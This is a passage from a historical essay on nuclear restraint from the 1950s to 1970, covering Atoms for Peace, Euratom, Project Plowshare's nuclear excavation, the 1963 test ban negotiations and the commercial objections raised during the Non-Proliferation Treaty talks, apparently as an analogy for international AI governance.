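Eisenhower's fuel bank was never created. Many members of Congress distrusted an agency that included the Soviet Union and its allies, and preferred to send nuclear material directly to countries they chose. Direct deals also gave the United States more economic and political leverage over the buyers. When the Senate approved American membership in 1957, it required Congress to approve every transfer of nuclear material to the agency. The agency therefore started work with little to distribute. It later became a model for some proposals to control AI internationally.

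The number of direct deals grew quickly. The first agreement under the 1954 Atomic Energy Act was with Turkey, in May 1955, and Fischer counts agreements with 42 countries by the end of 1959. Holl and colleagues count only 37 countries and West Berlin in 1961, with 14 agreements on power reactors and 38 on research reactors. The two counts may cover different things. Most of the agreements were for research rather than electricity. The United States supplied reactor fuel and technology, along with isotopes for medicine and agriculture. It normally leased fuel for research reactors and sold it for power reactors.

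American inspectors had roughly the same rights under these agreements as the agency's inspectors had under the statute, and under most agreements the agency was expected to take over inspections eventually. The Soviet Union had signed agreements with 26 countries by 1968. It asked buyers to promise peaceful use and return used fuel, but it did not ask for inspections. Returning the fuel was a safeguard in itself, because it left the buyer with no plutonium to extract. But a country that disliked inspections could now buy from the Soviet Union, and American politicians were well aware of the competition. Senator John Pastore said that if the Soviet Union were first to bring atomic energy to Asia, "we shall have lost the battle".

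In March 1957, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty in Rome founding a third arrangement, Euratom. Their coal production was declining, they had already used the best sites for dams, and the closing of the Suez Canal in late 1956 had shown how easily they could lose their oil. The Eisenhower administration backed Euratom more strongly than any other peaceful nuclear programme abroad, and expected American companies to profit by selling it equipment.

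On paper, Euratom came closer to the 1946 plan than the IAEA did. The community was to own the enriched uranium and plutonium in its members' civilian plants and be their only lawful supplier of nuclear fuel. But users kept an unlimited right to use and consume the fuel they had lawfully obtained, so Euratom's ownership was mostly a way of keeping track of the material. Its inspectors' rights of access were worded almost the same as those of the IAEA's inspectors, but they checked only that users used the material as declared, and they had no authority over material for defence. France could therefore belong to Euratom and build a bomb. Euratom's six members later resisted letting the IAEA inspect plants that Euratom already inspected.

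### The case that sharing spread the bomb

While preparing for the 1956 conference, the AEC's staff realised that promoting nuclear energy conflicted with controlling it. They considered mixing gamma-ray emitters into nuclear material so that inspectors could trace it, but this proved impracticable. One task force estimated that monitoring a single chemical plant of moderate size would take 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the AEC's international division, considered whether the United States should therefore drop Atoms for Peace. He concluded that it should not, because Eisenhower would lose face and other suppliers, less worried about bombs, would take over the market.

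Hall's prediction was reasonable. France published its method for extracting plutonium from used fuel at the 1955 Geneva conference, without any agreement or inspection, partly to put pressure on the United States. After the Suez crisis, it decided to give Israel a reactor at Dimona and the technology to extract plutonium from its fuel. Neither transfer was part of Eisenhower's programme, and stopping the programme would not have prevented them.

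CIRUS is harder to excuse. Before the IAEA existed, Canada agreed to supply the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both on India's promise of peaceful use. India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear explosion. Critics can fairly blame civilian assistance for this, but that assistance came without inspectors, so it doesn't show that safeguarded assistance would have had the same result.

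The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann tested the general criticism in *Spreading Temptation* (2009), using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in making a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. He argues that civilian help trains scientists and provides equipment, which lowers the cost of a weapons programme and makes leaders more confident that it will work, so they are more tempted to seek a bomb in a security crisis. He found the effect even for help that most people consider harmless, such as research reactors and training. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, similarly found that the IAEA's own technical assistance was associated with weapons programmes when it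 related to making or processing nuclear fuel.

Governments that already want a bomb have more reason to ask for civilian help, which could bias these results. Fuhrmann controlled for factors such as security threats, but a government's secret intentions are hard to control for. A signed agreement is also a crude measure of assistance, since some agreements led to reactors and others to almost nothing.

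The kind of help a country received may also matter. Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) found that the most sensitive transfers, such as plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, made recipients more likely to acquire weapons. These plants gave countries the hardest part of a bomb programme, while a country with a small research reactor had much further to go.

Nicholas Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that most people overstate the link between nuclear energy and proliferation. He accepts that nuclear power makes a country more capable of building bombs, but argues that it also brings foreign attention, which makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and gives the country more to lose if its suppliers impose sanctions. Miller and Fuhrmann could both be largely right, since Miller's argument is about power programmes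 and Fuhrmann's is about assistance. Most of the countries that received American or Soviet help never tried to build a bomb, which is compatible with Fuhrmann's finding that help raised the odds.

Nuclear Engineering International reports another criticism, that Atoms for Peace gave political cover to the biggest nuclear build-up in American history. This seems right at least as far as the original plan goes, because the agency was supposed to draw material out of weapons stockpiles and could not do so without a working fuel bank.

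### Whether the promise bought restraint

The earlier inequality, $S > M + G$, needs an extra term here. If $A$ is the value of the help a country gets only by accepting the limit, then it agrees when

$$S + A > M + G$$

Most countries that signed up in the 1950s had no weapons programme, so $M$ was small for them. $G$ was also small, because inspection made a reactor less convenient to run but did not stop it from running. A modest $A$ could then be enough, which explains why so many governments accepted foreign inspectors within a few years of the Soviet Union's refusal. High expectations of atomic power made agreement easier here, whereas the uniqueness claim assumes they make it harder. India also fits the inequality, since Bhabha expected an unusually large gain from plutonium and fought hardest against the rules on it.

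The weakness is the phrase "only by accepting the limit". Once a country could get a reactor from the Soviet Union without inspectors, $A$ shrank to the difference between the two offers. Suppliers competing for customers also have reasons to relax their conditions, and an agency with little fuel of its own couldn't offer better terms. The IAEA applied its first safeguards in 1959, to three tons of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor. Its first general inspection rules, in 1961, covered only reactors producing less than 100 megawatts of heat, and it extended them to larger reactors in 1964.

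The promise probably produced a little restraint in the 1950s, but it also made more restraint necessary. It got governments to accept inspection in principle, and it ruled out slowing the technology down. Whether that was worthwhile depends mostly on how far other countries would have got without American help. The French and Soviet records suggest that they would have got quite far, though more slowly, and the delay might have been useful.

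## Peaceful nuclear explosions and the 1963 test ban

On 27 June 1957, a month before the IAEA's statute came into force, the AEC approved a programme to find civilian uses for nuclear explosions. The idea came partly from the Suez crisis of 1956. As Pell recounts in *"Peaceful" nuclear explosives?* (2023), the crisis led Harold Brown, a physicist at the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, to wonder whether nuclear explosives could dig new canals.

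Livermore ran the programme and named it Project Plowshare, after the biblical promise that nations will beat their swords into ploughshares. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Plowshare Program*, the device designs were so close to weapon designs that the AEC could not declassify them. The AEC therefore started the programme in secret and announced it only in June 1958.

### How a buried explosion moves earth

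A nuclear device that explodes underground vaporises the rock around it and leaves a cavity full of hot gas at enormous pressure. Whether the explosion breaks through the surface depends mostly on its depth. If it doesn't, the gas cools, the roof of the cavity falls in, and a column of broken rock, called a chimney, forms above it. Livermore's Rainier test produced a chimney in September 1957 with a 1.7-kiloton explosion at 900 feet (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). Engineers hoped to use such chimneys to free oil and gas or to store them.

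If the device is shallower, the gas pushes the ground up into a dome, bursts through it and throws the rock outwards. Some of the rock falls back into the crater. Engineers had to get the depth right. When they set off three 40,000-pound charges of TNT in Nevada in March 1960, the one at 17 feet dug a crater 24 feet deep, the one at 34 feet dug 28 feet, and the one at 80 feet dug only 7 feet. A charge that is too shallow loses its energy to the air, and one that is too deep lifts ground that then drops back into the hole. For a canal, engineers would fire a row of charges together so that the craters joined up. The first nuclear row, five devices of about one kiloton each, dug a ditch 855 feet long and 65 feet deep in March 1968.

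Nuclear excavation almost always releases radioactivity, because the gas that throws out the rock also contains the remains of the device. Most of the radioactive material stays in the melted rock or falls back into the crater, but some escapes as gas and fine dust, which the wind carries away. Designers could reduce the amount by getting more energy from fusion and less from fission, but they could not eliminate it, because a fusion explosion needs a fission explosion to start it and its neutrons make the surrounding soil radioactive.

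### Why advocates thought it would be cheap

In May 1964 the AEC published the prices it expected to charge companies studying possible projects. A 10-kiloton explosive would cost $350,000. A 2-megaton explosive, with 200 times the energy, would cost $600,000, or 30 cents per ton of TNT equivalent.

Two tests in Nevada's desert soil give a rough idea of how much earth that energy would move. In October 1960, 500 tons of TNT dug out about 100,000 cubic yards. In July 1962 a nuclear device of 104 kilotons, 208 times as powerful, dug out 75 times as much. If $V$ is the volume of earth and $W$ the energy of the explosion, these results fit

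$$V \propto W^{0.8}$$

Applying this to the AEC's prices gives the cost of the explosive for each cubic yard:

| Explosive | Price in 1964 | Estimated earth moved | Cost per cubic yard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | $350,000 | 1.2 million cubic yards | 30 cents |
| 2 megatons | $600,000 | 80 million cubic yards | Under 1 cent |

Nuclear digging was appealing because no contractor with ordinary machines could have moved earth for less than a cent a cubic yard. But two tests are weak evidence for a scaling rule, and hard rock is more difficult to move than desert soil. The figures also omit the costs of drilling the shafts, evacuating the area and waiting for the radiation to fade. Nuclear digging was very cheap only with huge explosions, which made the fallout and ground shock worse.

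Comparisons for whole projects were much less favourable. The U.S. Department of Energy reports that Plowshare's planners were generally confident they could finish projects safely, but less confident they could do so more cheaply than by conventional means. In early 1969 the American and Australian governments agreed to study a nuclear harbour at Cape Keraudren, on Australia's north-west coast, but they stopped that March because the economic case was too weak.

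### The Alaskan harbour and the sea-level canal

Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, was the programme's best-known advocate. In October 1958, as director of Livermore, he proposed studying two harbours in Alaska, a canal across the Alaskan peninsula, a channel through a Pacific reef, and ways of getting oil from shale and tar sands. He wrote in a 1962 book, "We will change the earth's surface to suit us."

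Project Chariot, a harbour to be blasted at Cape Thompson in north-west Alaska, was the first scheme to get beyond a proposal. Livermore originally planned five thermonuclear explosions with a combined yield of 2.4 megatons. It then switched to smaller devices, which saved several million dollars, and by November 1960 had settled on one device of 200 kilotons for the harbour and four of 20 kilotons for the entrance channel.

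The Inupiat community of Point Hope was 48 kilometres from the site, which supporters called a wasteland far from any people. Its residents hunted caribou on the land and knew about the fallout from the American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954. They formed a village council, wrote letters of objection, and questioned the AEC's right to use the land. Biologists at the University of Alaska also complained that the project had no plans for ecological studies. The AEC then paid for 42 such studies, which confirmed that radioactive material passed from lichens to the caribou that ate them, and then to the Inupiat. Fieldwork ended in 1962, and the AEC never set off the explosions.

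Other plans included a cut through California's Bristol Mountains for a railway and a motorway, and a stretch of a waterway in Mississippi. The most ambitious was a sea-level canal across Central America, which would have none of the locks that raise and lower ships in the Panama Canal. In April 1962 President Kennedy asked the AEC and the Army Corps of Engineers to assess whether nuclear explosives could dig one. In September 1964 Congress authorised $17.5 million for a commission to compare routes and methods.

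Some of the interest in these schemes was probably military. Ernest Graves, who directed the Army's cratering group at Livermore, said in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Ernest Graves* that there was "no question" the laboratory's civilian scientists saw Plowshare as a way to keep nuclear testing going. They may have been presenting part of the military advantage $M$ in the restraint inequality as economic gain $G$. Enthusiasm at Livermore is therefore weaker evidence of a large expected gain than the money Congress spent on the canal study.

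### The moratorium and the Sedan test

Arms control stopped Plowshare less than five months after the project became public. Public alarm about fallout had grown since 1954, when a 15-megaton American test contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how the Soviet Union halted its tests in March 1958 and put Washington under pressure to do the same. On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a permanent ban in Geneva, and all three suspended testing during the talks.

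The moratorium covered all nuclear tests, so Livermore could not test Plowshare devices. Its engineers spent the time on chemical explosives and surveys, without knowing whether a treaty would allow underground explosions. In May 1960 Teller presented the programme to Eisenhower and members of the cabinet, but the president did not resume testing. For almost three years the government put a negotiation about weapons ahead of a technology that some of its own officials expected to be profitable. The choice was easy, however, because no excavation project was ready to begin.

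The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961, and the United States followed two weeks later. On 6 July 1962 Livermore set off the Sedan test in Nevada, the 104-kiloton explosion on which the estimates above are based. The device, buried 635 feet down, moved about 12 million tons of earth and left a crater 1,280 feet across and 320 feet deep. The test showed that one device could dig a hole the size of a small harbour, but the wind carried fallout as far as Iowa and South Dakota.

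### The exemption given up in Moscow

By 1963 the three governments had failed to agree on inspections to detect secret underground tests. They turned to a narrower treaty that would ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The United States and Britain had proposed such a treaty in August 1962, and Article II of their draft made an exception for peaceful explosions.

The final talks opened in Moscow on 15 July 1963. W. Averell Harriman led the American delegation, and Gromyko, who had rejected Baruch's plan 17 years earlier, spoke for the Soviet Union. On 17 July, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 184 from Moscow, July 17*, Gromyko proposed dropping both the exception for peaceful explosions and an American clause that would let countries withdraw from the treaty. Harriman answered that the United States had to have the withdrawal clause.

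Washington had already authorised Harriman to give up the exception for peaceful explosions in return for a withdrawal clause, on the understanding that a later amendment could restore peaceful uses. That evening he reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Gromyko seemed willing to accept the trade. Two days later he formally offered, "though with reluctance", to give up the exception, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 223 from Moscow, July 19*. He suggested that the withdrawal clause might be a breaking point, because Kennedy needed it to get the treaty through the Senate.

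The Americans had asked for a right to withdraw only after a nuclear explosion in one of the banned environments, but Gromyko disliked any reference to a possible violator. The final text instead let a country leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" had jeopardised its supreme interests. This still addressed the American worry that another power, above all China, would go on testing.

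Harriman also put the plan for a future amendment on record with Gromyko on 22 July. He said Khrushchev had told him the day before about great Soviet projects to build canals and reverse the flow of a river, and that the United States was considering a new canal across Panama. Any party that wanted such a project could propose an amendment. Gromyko agreed that the Soviet Union would consider one without committing itself in advance, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 271 from Moscow, July 22*. An amendment would need the votes of a majority of the parties, including all three original ones.

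The leaders on both sides were therefore thinking about canals when they agreed to a treaty that would obstruct canal-building. The peaceful-use exemption delayed the Moscow talks by only a few days, and the United States valued it less than a right of withdrawal that it hoped never to use. But American negotiators did not think they were giving up the canal for good, because they expected that they could seek an amendment once the technology was ready.

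The parties signed the treaty on 5 August 1963. Jacobson and Stein (1966) reprint it in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*. Article I covers any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion", so it applies to peaceful explosions too. It bans all such explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It also bans an explosion anywhere else, including underground, if it "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country that carries it out.

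This debris clause hindered excavation more than it hindered weapons development. Weapon designers could move their tests deep underground, and Burr and Montford point out that the treaty made such tests routine. Engineers digging a canal could not bury their explosions that deep, because the blast had to break the surface. The isthmus of Panama is only about 50 miles wide, so almost any wind would have carried debris over the sea or into another country. The treaty is unusual among the episodes so far because it restrained an economic use of nuclear technology more tightly than it restrained the weapon.

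### What the Senate heard

Teller opposed the treaty and wanted testing to continue. Against a complete ban, he argued that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing underground, but that argument did not apply to a treaty that allowed underground tests. In a Senate debate reprinted in *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), a senator said that every committee witness except Teller thought the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and that the treaty's advantages outweighed its risks. The senator was describing a disagreement about military strength, not about using nuclear explosions to dig harbours.

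Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, supported the treaty and told senators how it would affect Plowshare. The U.S. State Department's *Report Prepared by an Interagency Study Group of the National Security Council*, from September 1974, summarises his testimony. He said that explosions that stayed underground could continue, as could some work on excavation methods, and that the government would presumably seek an amendment if large excavations proved practical. He also said that a country's test would break the treaty if it sent enough debris abroad to establish that the contamination came from a recent test in that country.

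The Senate Foreign Relations Committee reported its understanding that the treaty would not "seriously" inhibit Plowshare. Seaborg said four years later that his assurances had been important in getting the treaty passed. If he was right, the economic promise of nuclear explosions slightly hindered agreement, because the administration had to persuade senators that little of it would be lost. The Senate's consent would also be weaker evidence than it looks that senators were willing to sacrifice those benefits. They knew that nobody could dig a Panama canal under the treaty as written, but they had reason to believe that development work would continue.

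### Cratering tests after the treaty

The government then argued for years about the meaning of the word "present". In the spring of 1964, U. Alexis Johnson's *Memorandum From the Deputy Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs* set out the positions of the two agencies most involved.

The AEC wanted to count debris as present only if it exceeded a small fraction of the limits in health regulations. It cited the American reactor at McMurdo in Antarctica, where a treaty forbids the disposal of radioactive waste. The United States considered the reactor's slight releases compatible with that ban, and Soviet representatives had visited the site. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that the 1963 treaty referred simply to the presence of debris, and that nothing in it suggested small amounts were acceptable. It feared that the Soviet Union would accuse the United States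 of breaking its word.

The agency's reading was more natural, and the AEC's position conflicted with Seaborg's own testimony. He had told senators that a violation depended on whether anyone could trace the debris to a test, not on whether it was dangerous, and a harmless cloud could easily be traceable.

The programme continued after the treaty, but its excavation tests were small. The AEC carried out five nuclear excavation experiments with a combined yield of about 42 kilotons, less than half of Sedan's. It devoted another nine tests to improving explosives for excavation, often by making them cleaner. In April 1965 the 4.3-kiloton Palanquin test unexpectedly made a crater and sent debris about 2,500 metres up. The debris nearly drifted into Canada, which undermined the AEC's claim that it could predict where radioactivity would go. The AEC did not set off another cratering explosion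 for almost three years.

The next one, Cabriolet, needed President Johnson's approval. The U.S. State Department's *Notes of Meeting* record his discussion with advisers in late 1967. Secretary of State Dean Rusk put the chance of a leak at 50–50. He said the choice was between Plowshare and the test ban treaty, and worried that a violation would hinder negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Seaborg put the chance at 20%, and said the cloud might raise the normal radioactivity of the air at the Canadian border by about a tenth. He said that dropping Cabriolet would mean dropping Plowshare.

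Robert Anderson, who chaired the canal commission, said that Congress would provide no more money until the government settled the treaty question. He expected the first ship to be 15 years away even if work began the next day. Donald Hornig, the president's science adviser, pointed out that Cabriolet would use the equivalent of 2,500 tons of explosive, while the canal needed about 10 million. Later tests would have to be far larger and would certainly require a change in the treaty. Charles Schultze, the budget director, thought it made no economic sense to pay for small tests without knowing whether the large ones would ever be legal. He also cited estimates that a delay of two or three years would do no harm.

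Johnson made no decision at the meeting, but the AEC set off Cabriolet on 26 January 1968. Two more cratering tests followed that year. The last, the 30-kiloton Schooner in December, released radioactivity beyond the test site. According to *The Nuclear Testing Program*, the government therefore approved no more cratering tests.

Early in 1969 President Nixon asked Seaborg how to speed up the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Seaborg, still pressing for Plowshare, put it first in his reply, *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (Seaborg)*. He asked for about $20 million in additional budget authority so that the AEC could finish a minimum set of cratering tests before the canal commission's deadline of December 1970. He also wanted a looser reading of the treaty. He complained that some officials counted debris as present if the most sensitive instruments could detect it,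 down to one atom in a roomful of air, and wrote that by this standard the Soviet Union had broken the treaty about 25 times. He accepted that the canal would eventually need a treaty amendment.

Nixon's government did not carry out the remaining tests. The canal commission reported on 1 December 1970 that the United States should not base any current decision on nuclear excavation being available. It was confident that people would use nuclear explosions for massive earth-moving projects "someday", and recommended continuing to develop the technology. But it said that if the country wanted a canal soon, it should dig one by conventional methods.

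### Whether excavation would have ended anyway

Much of the evidence suggests that nuclear excavation would have stalled even without the test ban. Chariot had stalled before the treaty existed, because of technical problems and worries about the environment. The canal commission estimated that up to 30,000 people might have to leave their homes before the explosions, and the United States would have needed the agreement of Panama or Colombia. The 1974 interagency report concluded that environmental concerns would probably have ruled out nuclear excavation inside the United States even without the treaty.

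The economic case for the canal was also weak. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Plowshare Program*, the commission found that traffic would not exceed the existing canal's capacity until 1995. At 5% interest, a dollar earned in 1995 was worth about 30 cents in 1970, so even a cheap new canal would have been hard to justify.

The treaty did not prevent Plowshare's natural gas explosions, because they stayed deep underground. Three gas tests cost more than $80 million, and no company ever sold the gas. If radioactivity and cost made the use that the treaty allowed fail, they would probably have made the use it obstructed fail too.

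The treaty nevertheless hurt the excavation program. Graves called it the "first major setback" for excavation and admitted to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers that the Panama project could not have gone ahead under its terms. The treaty contributed to the long gap between cratering tests and made Congress reluctant to fund them, so the canal commission had to report without the results it needed. Neighbouring countries might have tolerated small leaks. When debris from an American underground test reached Canada in December 1970, Keeny reported in *Memorandum From the Assistant Director of the Science and Technology Bureau* that the Canadians raised it quietly and did not consider it a violation. But that leak was an accident, and Canada might have reacted differently to a series of deliberate releases.

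What governments believed in 1963 matters more to the uniqueness claim than whether the explosions would have been profitable. The Sedan test had recently dug an enormous crater, the president had asked for a study of a nuclear canal, and Khrushchev was talking about canals too. The American and Soviet governments still agreed to a treaty that forbade such projects unless a majority of its parties, including both of them, consented to a change. Both knowingly accepted a restraint on an economic use of nuclear explosions.

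This case is much weaker evidence about how governments treat a large expected gain. Seaborg asked Nixon for only about $20 million, and no company depended on nuclear excavation for its income. The negotiators also believed they were postponing the gain rather than giving it up.

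## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the fear of losing nuclear markets, 1965 to 1970

The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the best test among these episodes of whether governments will accept limits on a technology they expect to be profitable. While diplomats negotiated it, American utilities were ordering reactors in large numbers, and companies in several other countries hoped to sell reactors of their own. By contrast, nobody had a nuclear excavation business to lose when governments signed the 1963 test ban.

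The French nuclear official Bertrand Goldschmidt dates the negotiation to 1965–1968, after China's first nuclear test in October 1964. The formal talks were held in an 18-country disarmament committee in Geneva, though France refused to take its seat. The American and Soviet co-chairmen, William Foster and Alexei Roshchin, worked out most of the text in private.

### Reactor orders during the talks

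American utilities ordered only 19 reactors between 1955 and 1964, many of them small prototypes. They then ordered 75 in four years, according to Montgomery and Quirk's *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (1978). The count by Holl and colleagues reaches the same total a year earlier, perhaps because they counted orders at an earlier stage.

| Year | US reactor orders | Stage of the treaty |
|---|---|---|
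| 1965 | 7 | Rival American and Soviet drafts |
| 1966 | 21 | Private agreement on the basic bans |
| 1967 | 31 | Joint draft with the safeguards article left blank |
| 1968 | 16 | Complete text in January, opened for signature in July |
| 1969 | 8 | West Germany signs in November |
| 1970 | 15 | Treaty takes effect in March |

Almost none of these plants were running yet. At the end of 1967 the country had about 1,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, roughly as much as one of the larger reactors on order.

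The boom owed a lot to General Electric and Westinghouse, which until mid-1966 sold complete plants at fixed prices. Both companies lost heavily on these plants, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), and their low prices led many utilities to underestimate what later plants would cost. This mistake doesn't weaken the test, because the expected gain $G$ depends on what people believed at the time.

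Even utilities with cheap coal ordered reactors. The Tennessee Valley Authority generated about three-quarters of its electricity from coal and paid far less than the national average for fuel. In 1966 it still ordered two reactors with a combined capacity of more than 2,000 megawatts, as Resources' *Nuclear Reactions* reported. The next year's orders surprised the industry, which had expected 1966 to remain the record, according to the newspaper report *31 Nuclear Plants Ordered For Construction in 1967*. In February 1968 Scientific American's *The Arrival of Nuclear Power* reported that nuclear plants made up nearly half of all new generating capacity on order.

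This enthusiasm cooled before the treaty took effect. According to Resources' *Nuclear Power's Growing Pains*, the nuclear share of new commitments fell from more than 50% in 1967 to under 40% in 1968 and about 15% in the first nine months of 1969. But orders recovered in 1970, and the largest official forecasts were still to come. Governments that signed in 1968 or 1969 had little reason to think nuclear power was finished.

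President Johnson expected nuclear power to grow, and in a message about the treaty he predicted that by 1985 the world's civilian power stations would probably make enough plutonium for tens of bombs a day. A bomb needs roughly 8 kilograms of the plutonium that power reactors produce, and a 1,000-megawatt reactor makes about 250 kilograms a year. At 20 bombs a day, Johnson's forecast implied about 230 large reactors. The world had roughly that much nuclear capacity in 1985, so he was about right. He gave this growth as a reason for the treaty, because more reactors would put more countries within reach of a bomb.

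### What West Germany feared

Under the treaty, states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone, and all other members promise not to make or acquire them. The bans also cover peaceful nuclear explosives, and this worried several governments.

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on these basic terms in December 1966. Washington had told its allies about the talks but had not consulted them on the wording, and West Germans were furious. In March 1967, Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, surveyed their complaints in *Reasons for West German Opposition to the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Hughes, 1967). He reported that the American embassy in Bonn thought "raging" was not too strong a word for the debate.

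Many of the complaints were economic. Willy Brandt, the foreign minister, told parliament that the treaty must not "further widen the already existing technological gap" between nuclear and non-nuclear countries. He wanted West Germany to share in the civilian know-how that the nuclear powers gained from weapons research. Helmut Schmidt, who led the Social Democrats in parliament, insisted that West German companies remain free to compete in the commercial uses of atomic energy. Fritz Berg, the president of the Federation of German Industry, had similar worries, as did former Chancellor Ludwig Erhard. Brandt and Schmidt both supported the treaty in principle, so these complaints weren't just excuses for rejecting it.

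German companies already had a foreign market to defend. In 1968 Siemens won the contract to build Argentina's first power reactor.

Other critics worried about inspectors. Two conservative members of parliament, Erik Blumenfeld and Karl Theodor zu Guttenberg, feared that IAEA inspectors from communist countries would steal industrial secrets. A third, Werner Marx, thought the Soviet Union could cripple West German research by claiming that civilian projects were secretly military. American and British officials pointed out that a country could veto individual inspectors, but a veto wouldn't stop the Soviet Union from making accusations.

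Inspection also seemed unfair because the treaty required it only for countries without nuclear weapons. West Germany and France both belonged to Euratom, whose inspectors checked their civilian plants. If the IAEA replaced Euratom, France would no longer face any inspections, while its competitors would face more. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's history of the Johnson years records that both the Germans and the Italians expected this to give France a commercial advantage.

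Experts disagreed about how serious the economic threat was. The reactor specialist Karl Wirtz told the cabinet's defence council that West German civilian research would not suffer from going without the by-products of weapons work, and most of the ministers present were reportedly relieved. Two or three weeks later the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker told conservative members of parliament that the draft would harm the country's industry and science. American officials agreed with Wirtz and said that their own civilian industry had gained little from military research.

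### Objections from Japan, Italy and others

Japan was mainly concerned about its own nuclear industry. Its government thought the existing IAEA inspections were too intrusive and would jeopardise the industry's development. In November 1967 the United States sent officials to Tokyo to reassure the Japanese government. They said the treaty would not ban research on uranium enrichment and would not treat breeder reactors as explosive devices. But they refused to share information on gaseous diffusion, the main American enrichment method, because it was too closely linked to weapons.

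In August 1967 Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, proposed that the nuclear powers sell fissile material to other countries below the market price and put part of the payments into a UN fund for poorer countries. The United States thought this was too much to pay for signatures to the treaty, and the Soviet Union also disliked the proposal. Italy later asked the co-chairmen to guarantee every party's right to obtain fissile material. They refused, though Foster said the existing text already covered supply.

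Brazil complained that the treaty would hold back poorer countries. Its foreign minister, José de Magalhães Pinto, accused the superpowers of denying them the right to develop their own technology. Belgium wanted to know whether Euratom countries would still get nuclear fuel if their talks with the IAEA failed. The United States called this a "largely theoretical possibility".

Economic fears were therefore common among industrial allies of the United States, which worried about losing secrets, customers, fuel or access to research. These fears had much less to do with cheap electricity, the benefit that economists of the 1950s had mostly studied.

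### Articles III and IV

The negotiators answered these objections mostly by changing the treaty. In February 1967 Johnson told the Geneva committee that he had instructed his delegation to take "the greatest care" not to hinder peaceful nuclear development. He also promised the full benefits of civilian nuclear technology, including any by-products of weapons research (Johnson, *Message to the Delegates to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee*, 1967). By April the Americans had put several West German suggestions into the draft, according to the Wilson Center's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty and Germany* (1967).

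Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. This went much further than the agency's earlier rules, which covered only plants that used the agency's help or that governments had chosen to submit. But the safeguards' "exclusive purpose" is to check that a country isn't diverting nuclear energy to explosives. The article's third paragraph also requires them to "avoid hampering the economic or technological development of the Parties". According to Ozga, industrial countries without nuclear weapons pushed for that paragraph to protect their companies.

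Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all parties to research, produce and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. The May 1967 draft provided only for an exchange of information, but the final article also covers equipment and materials. The General Assembly's June 1968 resolution commending the treaty was more explicit. According to the UN's record of the debate, the resolution's sponsors added a statement that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear material and the equipment to process it.

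These promises are weaker than they sound, because neither article obliges any company or government to sell a particular plant to a particular customer. Two months after the treaty opened for signature, Spain was complaining that limits on exports of enrichment technology violated the spirit of Article IV.

But Article IV left the most sensitive plants legal. American officials told the Italians that the treaty would not prevent a European enrichment plant. They told the Australians that enriching uranium and stockpiling fissile material were allowed under safeguards. In 1946 Barnard and colleagues had wanted an international agency to own every such plant. In 1968 governments kept the right to own them largely because they expected to need them for civilian power, though Australia also wanted to know how close the treaty would let it come to a bomb.

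### Johnson's offer and the Euratom compromise

On 2 December 1967 Johnson offered to let the IAEA apply safeguards in the United States too, excluding only activities "with direct national security significance". The offer would take effect once safeguards applied under the treaty. Britain made a similar offer, but the Soviet Union refused to allow any inspection on its territory.

Johnson's offer was meant to put American companies under the same burden as their German and Japanese competitors. It did almost nothing to prevent the spread of weapons, since the United States already had thousands of them and inspectors had no reason to check whether an American power station was secretly supplying a bomb programme. The offer is good evidence that American officials thought the commercial objection needed an answer.

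Canada had objected to a system that discriminated against countries without weapons, but it dropped the objection when it learned that the offer was coming. Other allies welcomed the announcement but still couldn't agree on a safeguards article. Four days after the announcement, Italy would not support any of the three available drafts.

The remaining problem was Euratom. The Soviet Union saw Euratom's inspections as just allies inspecting each other. Euratom's members feared that IAEA inspectors would make their own system redundant and weaken European integration. In March 1967 the United States proposed a compromise: the IAEA would verify Euratom's work, but would take over the inspections if the two agencies had not reached an agreement within three years. The Euratom countries rejected the takeover clause, and Roshchin then rejected the version without it.

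On 1 September Roshchin offered wording that let countries make agreements with the IAEA "either individually or together with other states". Euratom could then negotiate for its members without being named in the treaty. In October its experts set out five principles, including that safeguards should follow nuclear material instead of covering whole plants, that the IAEA should verify Euratom's safeguards instead of replacing them, and that existing supply commitments to Euratom countries should continue during the talks.

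The treaty limited safeguards to nuclear material partly to keep inspectors away from industrial secrets. Soviet negotiators had wanted the broader word "activities". According to the U.S. State Department, Foster argued that only the materials could be used to make bombs, and that inspectors could still enter the plants where countries used or stored them. His argument is reasonable for a plant that contains nuclear material, but it leaves out a workshop where engineers design a bomb without any.

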